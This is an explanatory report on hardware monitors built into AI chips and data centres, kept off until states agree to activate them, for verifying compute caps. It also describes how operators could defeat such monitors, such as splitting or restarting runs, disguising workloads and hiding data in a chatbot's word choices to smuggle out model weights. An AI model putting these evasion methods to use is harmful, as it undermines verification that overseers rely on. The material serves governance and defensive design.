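# AI monitoring that is built in advance and kept switched off: design, safeguards and reliability

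## What it means to build AI monitoring and leave it off

In AI governance, a dormant capability is a monitoring function that engineers build into AI chips or data centres and that does nothing until an authorised person switches it on. The idea comes from work on international agreements. States might one day agree to limit the size of AI models that anyone may train, or to keep civilian data centres out of military use, and each would want to know whether the others were complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess one another's compliance. Without it, they argue, states can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They contrast this with the Intermediate-Range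 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible.

The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced government-to-government talks on AI safety as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no such statement at the time of writing. Monitoring equipment built now would therefore exist before the rules it is meant to support.

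### Why the checking happens at the chip

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms in secret, but computing power comes from hardware that someone has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power the usual target of governance. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power. Access is excludable because governments can stop sales. Training is quantifiable because engineers can count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into a model, and the total roughly indicates what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But regulators there rely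 on figures that the companies report themselves, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them.

Very few firms make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A requirement on a handful of companies would therefore cover nearly every new AI chip. A brief for the United Nations (2025) accordingly called computing power one of the most promising areas for verification.

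FLOP totals are an increasingly poor proxy for a model's ability, because each year developers need less computation to reach a given level. Start-ups have also already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. A monitor designed around today's thresholds would need adjusting throughout its service, which is one reason designers want its rules in software.

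### Firmware, signatures and the guarantee processor

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. Unlike the circuits, it can change after the chip leaves the factory, when the owner installs an update. Manufacturers use digital signatures to keep outsiders from running their own firmware on the chip. The manufacturer computes a signature from the firmware and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot produce a new signature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the firmware's signature at start-up, which is called secure boot. Whoever holds the signing key therefore controls what the firmware does, including whether it records anything.

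The most comprehensive proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), puts the monitoring in a separate, smaller computer called a guarantee processor. The whole system is called a FlexHEG. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign them. It can also sign statements about this traffic, for example that a model took fewer than an agreed number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. The AI chip and the guarantee processor share a sealed enclosure. If someone tries to open it, a separate tamper-detection system erases the private key, so the device can no longer sign anything. Designers could also have that system blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

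The guarantee processor's firmware can also be replaced. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners might have to install an update every three months or so, and that the guarantee processor would block the AI chip if they fell behind. Updates would let the parties fix security holes and change the rules. They would also make the device's behaviour depend on who may sign the next update.

### The problem of timing

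New chips take years to design and more years to displace the ones already in data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. If work began in 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari compares this with how long chip-making might stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on such mechanisms, which is until around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten, who think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, don't say when it might. Still, if states begin building only after they have agreed on a rule, they may have to wait years before they can check compliance, and this wait is likely to come when the rule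 is most urgent.

Much of the field agrees that this work should start early. Petrie and colleagues write that it may need to start several years before anyone needs the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says serious efforts must begin now. MIRI, an institute that favours halting the race to more powerful AI, makes the same case for research into secure chips in the *Summary* of its verification research.

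The argument is weaker for equipment outside the chip. Harack and colleagues estimate that such devices, for instance hardware in a data centre's network that keeps a tamper-evident record of traffic, might take as little as several months of focused effort, and older production lines could make them. MIRI notes that inspectors could count chips and set up cameras almost immediately if the host let them in. But Harack and colleagues also judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today and would become verifiable after about five years of serious work, and they leave open what the network devices would cost at scale. The case for starting the research early therefore seems sound, but the case for putting a monitor into every chip early is more doubtful, and early installation brings most of the danger.

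When a monitor is installed before an agreement exists, nobody has agreed what it is for or who controls it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Ansari adds that hardware controls give a few chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States, power over essential infrastructure, and that importing states will resist. The FlexHEG proposal's sketch of how the technology might arrive shows how the equipment could acquire a new purpose at every stage, even if each step is sensible. Companies first adopt the security features to protect their models, governments then require them in some data centres abroad as a condition of export, and rival states only later use the same equipment to check compliance with a treaty.

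Building a monitor early can also reduce trust in it. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, which makes it very hard to show that a monitor has no hidden functions. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept a monitor that an American firm had installed years before. Petrie and colleagues propose that the states share design documents and source code and take samples apart. They also propose that the states treat the first generation of monitors as a stopgap while they design a replacement together.

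### Absent, inactive, active

A monitoring function is absent when the hardware cannot perform it and no update could change that. It is installed but inactive when the parts are in place but it collects, stores and sends nothing. It is active when it records or reports. Activation is the authorised step from inactive to active. A dormant capability is both valuable and dangerous because activation could be quick. With the hardware already installed, it could take only the time needed to sign and install an update, while building the capability from nothing takes years.

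Monitoring on some chips now in use may be closer to inactive than to absent, though nobody has declared a monitor in them. The H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use, which Nvidia included for other reasons and which engineers could adapt for governance. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because firmware can reach them and their designers built them for debugging. Petrie and colleagues recommend studying whether processors already present on AI hardware could serve as guarantee processors after only a firmware update. Declining to build a dormant capability therefore does not by itself rule out surveillance through the chip.

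Four safeguards are meant to make the inactive state tolerable. Suppose ten states fit their data centres with monitors in case they later agree to cap training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Inactivity means that until they agree, the monitors gather nothing, and outsiders have some way to confirm this. Minimal disclosure means that an active monitor reports whether a run crossed the cap and reveals nothing else about the model, the data or the customer. Shared control of activation means that no single state can turn the monitors on, because activation needs signatures from several of the ten. Expiry means that permission to monitor lapses on a fixed date unless the states renew it, so monitoring does not continue by default.

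### A monitor and a switch

Verification means checking whether a party follows a rule, while enforcement means making it comply. In this field, enforcement often means hardware that stops or slows a chip. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences, which are signed, time-limited permissions that a chip needs in order to run. They acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use in effect creates a remote off-switch. The scheme stops a chip by withholding permission because the owner could block a command to stop. Ansari describes a related scheme in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

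Someone who misuses a monitor can learn secrets, such as what a rival is training or what a company's customers are doing, and the victim may never find out. A switch that can turn off computing remotely carries a different risk. Its controller can threaten to shut down a hospital network or a national laboratory along with the offending training run, and a mistake or a lost key could shut them down by accident. The harm would be obvious at once. Existing arms control relies mostly on monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works with the consent of member states and cannot disable a reactor remotely.

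Petrie and colleagues use this difference to defend a verification-only design, arguing that it would give states no new coercive power, since determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. This defence holds for coercion but is less persuasive for surveillance, because a capability that a state could build at great expense differs from one already installed in every data centre. A verification-only design may also not stay that way, because, as they observe, a device that can check a claim on the spot can probably enforce the corresponding rule too. On such hardware, a new firmware version could add enforcement, so a promise to install only a monitor is only as reliable as the controls on signing updates.

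### Wrongful use and failure on demand

The design can go wrong in two ways. The first is wrongful use, where someone uses the capability before any agreement, without the required approval, for a purpose nobody agreed to, or after the permission has ended. Surveillance creep, the gradual spread of monitoring to new purposes, people or data, is a slow form of wrongful use. The second is what engineers call failure on demand, where the parties activate the capability properly but it does not work, because a key has gone missing, the firmware no longer suits the chips, or owners have learned to defeat it.

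Safeguards against wrongful use tend to make a monitor more likely to fail when it is needed. Each extra signature required for activation is another that may not arrive in a crisis, and an expiry date can fall in the middle of a dispute. Faults also go unnoticed in equipment that never runs. Petrie and colleagues count on early real-world use to expose flaws and build trust, and a monitor that stays off provides much less of that experience. A monitor in constant use, under a single authority with permanent power to activate it, would be dependable, but few rivals would accept it.

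### The proposals and their readiness in 2026

The FlexHEG design, published in April 2025, is the closest thing to a blueprint for a dormant capability, because its rules are optional and changeable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap training runs and verify the caps by tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals from 2024 and 2025. The four that specify a ceiling on training set it between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and any monitor built in advance would have to accommodate that thousandfold range.

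Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings that matter most here run as follows.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power metering, to spot large facilities | Currently deployable |
| Locating a chip by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Attestation (a device's signed statement of what it is running) on commercial hardware | Near-term |
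| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims about training | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval by several parties | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Nobody had built a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chip-makers or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have disclosed.

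Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chips in known locations. They expect that inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and on-chip mechanisms could together prevent violations, with cutting the power as a last resort. Their confidence rests largely on people with physical access to the site, so it does not conflict with Ansari's doubts about the chip-based tools. A built-in monitor would do part of the inspectors' work less intrusively and more cheaply.

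Neither approach helps with chips that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a single open-source analysis, say satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. If the owner is hiding them, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. A state with such a cluster could break the cap even if every monitor in its declared data centres worked perfectly.

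Some of the groundwork exists. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them exposing its data to the others. The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data even while the chip is processing it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

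Joint approval, on which shared control of activation would depend, has the lowest rating in the table. Ansari is referring to states that jointly authorise training runs, but switching on a monitor by joint consent would raise much the same questions about who holds the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

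## Deciding what the monitor may reveal

States have to know what a monitor would reveal before they can settle who may switch it on. Suppose they have agreed on the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a host state wants to show that "no training run here exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP". A yes or no is enough to settle that claim. Under minimal disclosure, the verifier (the state or body that does the checking) learns only that answer, not the exact total.

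Such a short answer is useful only if the parties have agreed beforehand what its words mean. They need a list of the devices that "here" covers, which the verifier must also have, and a rule for when two jobs count as one "training run". They must also agree whether the cap refers to a total in FLOP or, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, to a processing speed in FLOP per second, because the two need different measurements.

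The wording of the rule determines how much the monitor has to examine. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, separate three tasks. Compute accounting measures how much computation took place. Workload classification distinguishes AI from other work, or training from inference (running a finished model for its users). Detailed workload verification examines the model or its data, for instance to check that a training set contained nothing on building weapons. A cap that applies to every large computation requires only accounting. If negotiators exempt inference as a concession to industry, monitoring can become more intrusive, because the monitor must also examine the work closely enough to classify it.

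Cryptographers have an exact standard for revealing no more than necessary, called a zero-knowledge proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that the verifier of such a proof can confirm that a claim is correct but learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. These proofs could in principle settle the FLOP question with mathematics alone, but they require an enormous amount of computation, and Harack and colleagues doubt that they can answer most questions in AI governance. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a less computationally demanding way to check training, still describes proof systems as too demanding for routine use on large models.

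The FlexHEG design replaces the mathematical proof with a trusted device, the guarantee processor, which reads all the chip's traffic but releases only a signed answer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof. The comparison is fair as long as the device works as designed. However, the guarantee processor constantly handles the secret in readable form, which a mathematical proof never contains, so faulty or malicious firmware could leak it.

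### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways for a guarantee processor to check what a chip has done. The methods differ in how much information leaves the site.

| Method | What leaves the site | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed logs and snapshots | Nothing, or only hashes, until an audit; then memory contents, code and input data | Auditors |
| Automatic local scanning | A verdict | The guarantee processor |
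| Declared compute graph | A verdict | The guarantee processor, which also receives a description of the work from the developer |
| Restricted programming framework | A verdict | The framework and the guarantee processor |

**Hashed logs and snapshots.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the contents haven't changed, but nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash alone. At random moments, the device copies the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy in secure hardware. In an audit, the developer hands over the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. This method is the simplest to build, but an audit exposes almost everything. The audit also takes skilled engineers a lot of time, and they could still miss a workload designed to look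 innocent.

Later designs keep the hashes but remove the human reader. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter on its outgoing optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation without showing the data to the verifier. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check on training. A protected area of a processor recomputes one block of the work, compares the result with the recorded hashes and values, and returns only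 "pass" or "fail".

Random checks work well against large violations. If an operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 3,200 checks, that probability is 96 per cent if one record in a thousand is false, however much traffic there is, but only about 0.3 per cent if one in a million is false.

The design has a larger gap in the content of the traffic. An operator could hide data in a chatbot's ordinary answers by choosing between equally plausible words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) could get through even if the answers are checked by rerunning the computation. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that is roughly 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Two runs of the same computation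 can differ slightly in rounding even without tampering, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and data can be hidden within that tolerance. *OVIG* calls exact repetition difficult to deploy in optimised training. Cankaya and colleagues are more optimistic about inference and point to software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in 2026, which produces identical results each time on a large commercial model. But nobody has yet tested their whole device in practice.

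**Automatic local scanning.** This method requires no changes by the developer. The guarantee processor measures features such as clock cycles, power use, the number of chips involved and the pattern of traffic between them, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the work complies. Large training runs have a recognisable profile, with many chips working steadily near full capacity. O’Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise such a run by adding pointless computation or splitting the work across several data centres. A state that did not mind being caught could keep altering a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier's rules secret would make this harder, but rivals are unlikely to accept a monitor whose rules they can't inspect. The classifier will also flag some compliant work.

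**Declared compute graphs.** A compute graph is an ordered list of the operations that produce a result, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or moving data to another chip. The developer can submit the whole list in advance or declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random portion to check that the chip did what the developer declared. Developers can't write a complete fixed list in advance for a "mixture of experts" model, because the data determine which parts of the network run.

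Declaring operations as they happen solves that problem but produces a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. The record for a job on 100,000 chips would therefore grow by 1 gigabyte per second. With a million chips it would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write, so the devices would have to summarise the record as they went. Because this method checks actual operations rather than general patterns, it should misjudge honest work less often than scanning does. Hidden conditions inside the chip that affect the result would still make checking difficult, and a badly timed check could leave a gap that someone could exploit to cheat.

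**Restricted programming frameworks** let developers reach the chip only through a limited set of commands. The framework might omit commands that a forbidden workload would need, or require the developer to enter the size of the model before training starts. This should avoid most false alarms, but developers have to rewrite their code and may lose techniques unrelated to the treaty. Engineers could adapt PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, but its developers did not write it to withstand attack. A framework that makes some work impossible already enforces a rule, so it fits poorly with a promise to install only a monitor.

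Keeping the monitor off until an agreement requires it changes how the methods rank. Scanning works on existing code, so it could start soon after activation, but it is the least accurate of the automatic methods. Compute graphs and frameworks are more accurate, but developers would have to adapt their software either years before any agreement or in a hurry after one.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

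A run near the cap uses thousands of chips, and the work done on any one of them doesn't reveal how large the run is. Ordinary bookkeeping is easy to falsify. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre that reports that 20 per cent of its computing went to training and the rest to inference, when all of it went to training one model. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

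Their solution is to track which computations could have influenced which data. It works in five steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its working memory, then on again.
2. The chip's guarantee processor creates a session identifier, a unique label for this period of use, and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. The guarantee processor raises the count as the chip works, using the chip's own counters, the code it runs or its power consumption.
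4. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its entire log in front of the message. The log lists every session that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
5. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sessions that its own log lacks. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the log is then the amount of computation that could have contributed to the result.

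If each chip passed on only a single running total, some work would be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. With separate entries, B returns a log that lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own 2,000 on record, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets 3,000. When two logs give different counts for the same session, the higher count is kept because a session's count never falls, so the higher figure is always more recent.

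Separate entries take up little space. An identifier needs 16 bytes and a count needs 12, which can hold numbers several hundred times larger than the cap. The log for a million sources is roughly 30 megabytes, while AI chips routinely send each other gigabytes. A chip may keep computing while it is still sending, so later work can affect data whose log has already gone out. The guarantee processor can allow for this by adding a margin to the count in advance and stopping the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

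Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could stop a run just below the cap, save the half-trained model to a file and load it into a "new" run whose compute count starts from zero. The guarantee processor would therefore record a hash of all incoming data and accept the data only if an auditor had certified it or it had been held for a set time. The auditor would inspect the data before certifying its hash, for example by checking samples to confirm that people wrote the text. For uncertified data, someone would have to show that the hash already existed a set time ago. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month wait, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in stages of 10<sup>26</sup> would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter freely as long as the log kept a running total.

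The method can undercount or overcount. It misses work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples, which the developer throws away. It can overstate a run because it includes everything that *could* have influenced the data. If two teams on the same cluster regularly exchange results, their logs merge, and the combined count might pass 10<sup>26</sup> even though neither team's run did.

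The log also reveals far more than the yes-or-no answer it supports. It shows how many chips took part and how hard each one worked, and the hashes of incoming data could reveal which certified datasets the developer used. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching the detailed log to exported results so that someone can later combine them without double counting, which improves accuracy but reduces secrecy. To disclose as little as possible, the guarantee processors would have to keep the log encrypted among themselves and release only the result of the comparison with the cap, as in the aggregate claims Petrie and colleagues describe.

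A dormant monitor does not count compute used before it is switched on. If the states activate it when a training run has already used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it treats the half-trained model as outside data with no compute history. Unless an auditor examines the model or the states impose a delay, the developer could add nearly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP more and finish at almost twice the cap without the monitor recording a violation.

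### One answer or a continuous feed

A monitor could instead send measurements all the time, much as Nvidia's telemetry service does for data centre operators. The verifier would notice violations sooner and could look into suspicions that nobody had foreseen. But measurements that seem harmless can reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues note that readings of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can leak the data it is processing even when the chip encrypts that data. Averages over longer periods avoid this danger, though they still allow estimates of how much computing took place and sometimes of what kind. An adversary might also use measurements with exact times to locate a military device.

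Even the procedure for connecting chips can regularly send information to outsiders. In one version of the FlexHEG design, guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority before their chips may exchange data, so the authority learns the layout of every cluster before each job starts. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each device looks up the others' keys in its own table, so no one outside receives a request.

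A single answer at the end of a run discloses much less, but by then a model over the cap may already exist. An alarm that goes off as soon as the count crosses the cap would be faster, but if only violations produce a message, the verifier can't tell whether the operator is complying or the monitor is broken. A weekly message that every count is still below the cap would solve this, and while the operator complies, it would reveal nothing else about the runs.

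### How repeated questions leak

The weekly message is safe only because the question never changes. If the verifier can choose the threshold, a series of yes-or-no answers reveals the secret number. Suppose a finished run used 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the verifier knows only that it stayed below the cap. The verifier asks whether the total was higher than half the cap, then keeps halving whatever range is left:

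| "Did the run exceed ...?" | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | 0 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | 2.5 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | 2.5 to 3.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3.125 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | 3.125 to 3.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

This is a binary search. After *n* questions the range is 10<sup>26</sup> divided by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so ten questions give the total to within a thousandth of the cap. Lowering the threshold in small equal steps would also work, but more slowly. Zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because they hide everything except the claim, and here the claims together reveal the secret.

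The FlexHEG design could make such a search fairly easy. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the firmware. This would make the cap easier to update, but it would also let a smaller group adjust the threshold repeatedly. States could limit this by writing a short list of thresholds into the agreement and having the device reject all others. Three thresholds, for example, would divide finished runs into four bands, and repeated checks would reveal only which band a run falls into. However, states couldn't respond as quickly when developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

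The agreement needs to fix the dates of the answers and the group of devices that each answer covers, as well as the thresholds. Otherwise, daily questions about an unfinished run would reveal the day on which it passed each threshold, and so roughly how fast it was going, and separate questions about each building would show where the work took place. Harack and colleagues propose limits on how many declarations a state may submit and how complex they may be, so that nobody can overload the verification system. A similar clause could limit the verifier's questions.

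Questions about content need tighter control than questions about quantity. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier who tests whether a developer's code uses a particular algorithm. One test reveals one fact, but a suite of them could reveal much of how the developer builds its models. In another of their examples, a verifier tests whether a rival's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the rival's military. The operator could inspect each test and refuse the harmful ones, but revealing a test in full lets a cheat prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest that experts from neutral states, or publicly available tests, could vet the secret ones, though they don't regard the problem as solved. A FLOP cap largely avoids this problem, because making the question public doesn't help anyone cheat.

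### False alarms and secret work

If the monitor reports a violation by mistake, the obvious way for an honest operator to clear it up is to show what the chips were really doing, but that may be what the operator most wants to hide. Refusing is also risky. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only one compliant job in a thousand, a site with 10,000 jobs a month would face this choice ten times a month. A hostile verifier might also prefer an oversensitive scanner, since each alarm is a chance to demand more information.

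Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could build a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm. This would show, without exposing the secret work, that the classifier makes that kind of mistake. But it is weak evidence about the flagged job, because a guilty operator could build the same program. It is probably most useful for correcting the classifier.

Harack and colleagues would send unresolved cases to human assessors working in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides monitor. The assessors would see only the material that the operator had agreed to show them. They would send out one bit per judgment, compliant or not, perhaps by a flag visible from outside the building. Microsoft and Huawei have set a partial precedent by letting governments examine their source code in controlled rooms. But engineers can't wipe an assessor's memory as they can a computer's,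 so assessors might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or governments for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Human review therefore suits only rare and serious disputes, and it would fail if the scanner produced ten a month.

### Delayed release and "black box" logs

Some secrets lose their value quickly. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, so Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to logs only after a set delay. Harack and colleagues describe one way to do this, called cryptographic escrow. The operator gives the verifier a hash of the record at once and the record itself later, so the operator can't rewrite it in the meantime. The states could start with a long delay and shorten it as trust grew,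 though the operator would want a longer delay than the verifier. The hash doesn't prove that the original record was true, and a lie could go unnoticed until the delay ran out, so Harack and colleagues want the verifier to open some entries early, ideally at random.

A "black box" log goes further by giving the verifier nothing in normal times. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, the device stores the record locally, and nobody opens it unless there has been an incident. The protection depends on what counts as an incident. If the agreement names specific events, such as a failed count or a broken seal on an enclosure, the operator knows when to expect an inspection. But if suspicion alone is enough, the verifier can get the log almost whenever it wants.

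Such a log has to hold enough detail to explain an event that nobody predicted, so it will contain far more than the answer to any agreed question. Depending on the method, the stored data could include medical records or classified intelligence. Cost will not keep the log small, as Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a deployed model adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running it. Once the log exists, anyone with permission to read it can put it to a new use. Police, courts or intelligence agencies may ask for that permission, as some police forces did with data from contact-tracing apps. Even a well-meant safeguard can widen the log's use. Petrie and Aarne propose running improved classifiers over old logs to find violations that earlier versions missed. This would discourage cheating, but it also means that operators can't know, when they do the work, what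 their logs will later be searched for.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk. Operators could delete data after a short time, perhaps days, if no discrepancy has come up. Customers could keep their own data and produce it on request. The verifier could pick a small random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the data behind them, so that the operator has to keep only the data for that sample. All of these make the log less useful for investigating past events. An investigator who arrives a month after an event may find that the data from the relevant week was deleted or was not in the sample.

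Black-box logs also conflict with the idea of a dormant capability, because a device that records while it waits for an incident is already monitoring, even if nobody reads the logs. If the ten states want their monitors to show what happened in the months before activation, such as how far a half-finished run had got, they have to accept recording during those months. Otherwise, auditors will have to reconstruct the history of every large model that exists when the states switch the monitors on.

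## Choosing how the capability is kept inactive

Negotiators could count several different arrangements as "off". An operator can leave an empty socket for a monitor, fit the monitor without its firmware, or install the firmware and disable it. A monitor can also record without reporting, or exist only as software that owners may choose to install. In general, leaving less work to do before the monitor runs lets the states activate it faster, but also makes it easier for an intruder to misuse. All of these arrangements save time compared with starting from nothing, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years if the monitor is built into new chips.

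### From an empty socket to optional software

The most cautious arrangement is to reserve a place for the monitor and leave it empty. Many servers already have a suitable place. Petrie and Aarne point to the trays of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized AI system, which have eight slots for plug-in drives. Operators may not use all of them. An operator could also replace an existing part with a version that contains a monitor. The best part to replace is probably the network card, because data travelling between servers has to pass through it and Amazon already fits its own cards in NVL72 systems. A device in a spare slot has to read the chip's memory through other components, which a skilled owner could alter to return false data.

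Fitting monitors into the sockets takes time. Suppose the ten states have a million chips, eight to a server, and each server needs one monitor. If a technician takes 15 minutes to fit each of the 125,000 monitors, a hundred technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about 39 days, provided the states had already made and stored the devices. Some methods also need somewhere to analyse the results. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured computing clusters among the things states would have to build before they could use network taps.

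Whether 39 days is too long depends on the size of the cluster. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, 10,000 chips take about 290 days to reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the technicians would finish early in the run. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days, so a developer could complete a whole run before the technicians finished. On the other hand, an intruder might fit one or two monitors in secret but could hardly fit thousands.

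If the operator fits the hardware without its firmware, the guarantee processor holds only a small start-up program that checks signatures and loads updates. Monitoring then can't be activated until its firmware has been written. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a simpler program, which stops a chip that has no valid licence, would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a robust version. Firmware that counts FLOP across thousands of chips would probably take longer. The states could write and review it in advance, but they should leave it unsigned, because anyone who obtained a signed copy could install it on any chip that accepted the signature.

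Owners also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment under export rules. Afterwards, the states would use rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse firmware older than a set version, to stop owners from returning to firmware without a monitor. But this also stops honest owners from returning to it once the permission to monitor has ended, so they have to wait for someone to sign a newer version without the monitor.

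A signed setting allows much faster activation. The complete firmware is already on the chip, but it runs the monitor only if a small file signed by the approvers permits it. Changing that file could take minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related scheme in which firmware limits a chip to a list of approved functions. A signed setting is also the easiest arrangement to abuse, because someone with the signing keys and remote access could activate the monitor without any change visible to a visitor to the building.

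An owner might try to reload an old "off" file after the states had switched the monitor on. To prevent this, each file can be numbered, and the chip can reject any file with a lower number than the last one it accepted. The chip must store that last number where the owner can't reset it. For a similar problem with licences, Petrie proposes fuses that the chip can burn permanently, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 50 and used one for each change, the states could switch the monitor on and off 25 times. Monthly drills would use them up in just over two years.

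A fuse can also be the switch itself. If burning it turns the monitor on, nobody can turn that monitor off again, even after the agreement ends. A fuse that permanently disables the monitor when burned protects the owner well, but the states then no longer have a dormant capability. In both cases the fuse has to control a circuit. If the firmware only checks whether the fuse is burned, altered firmware can skip the check.

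A monitor that records locally without reporting is, like a black-box log, not really inactive. The hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues propose comes close to this. The verifier would activate it by making a first demand to check some of the data that the operator keeps. Activation could be almost immediate and would also cover the period before it. The operator would know about every demand, because only the operator can supply the data.

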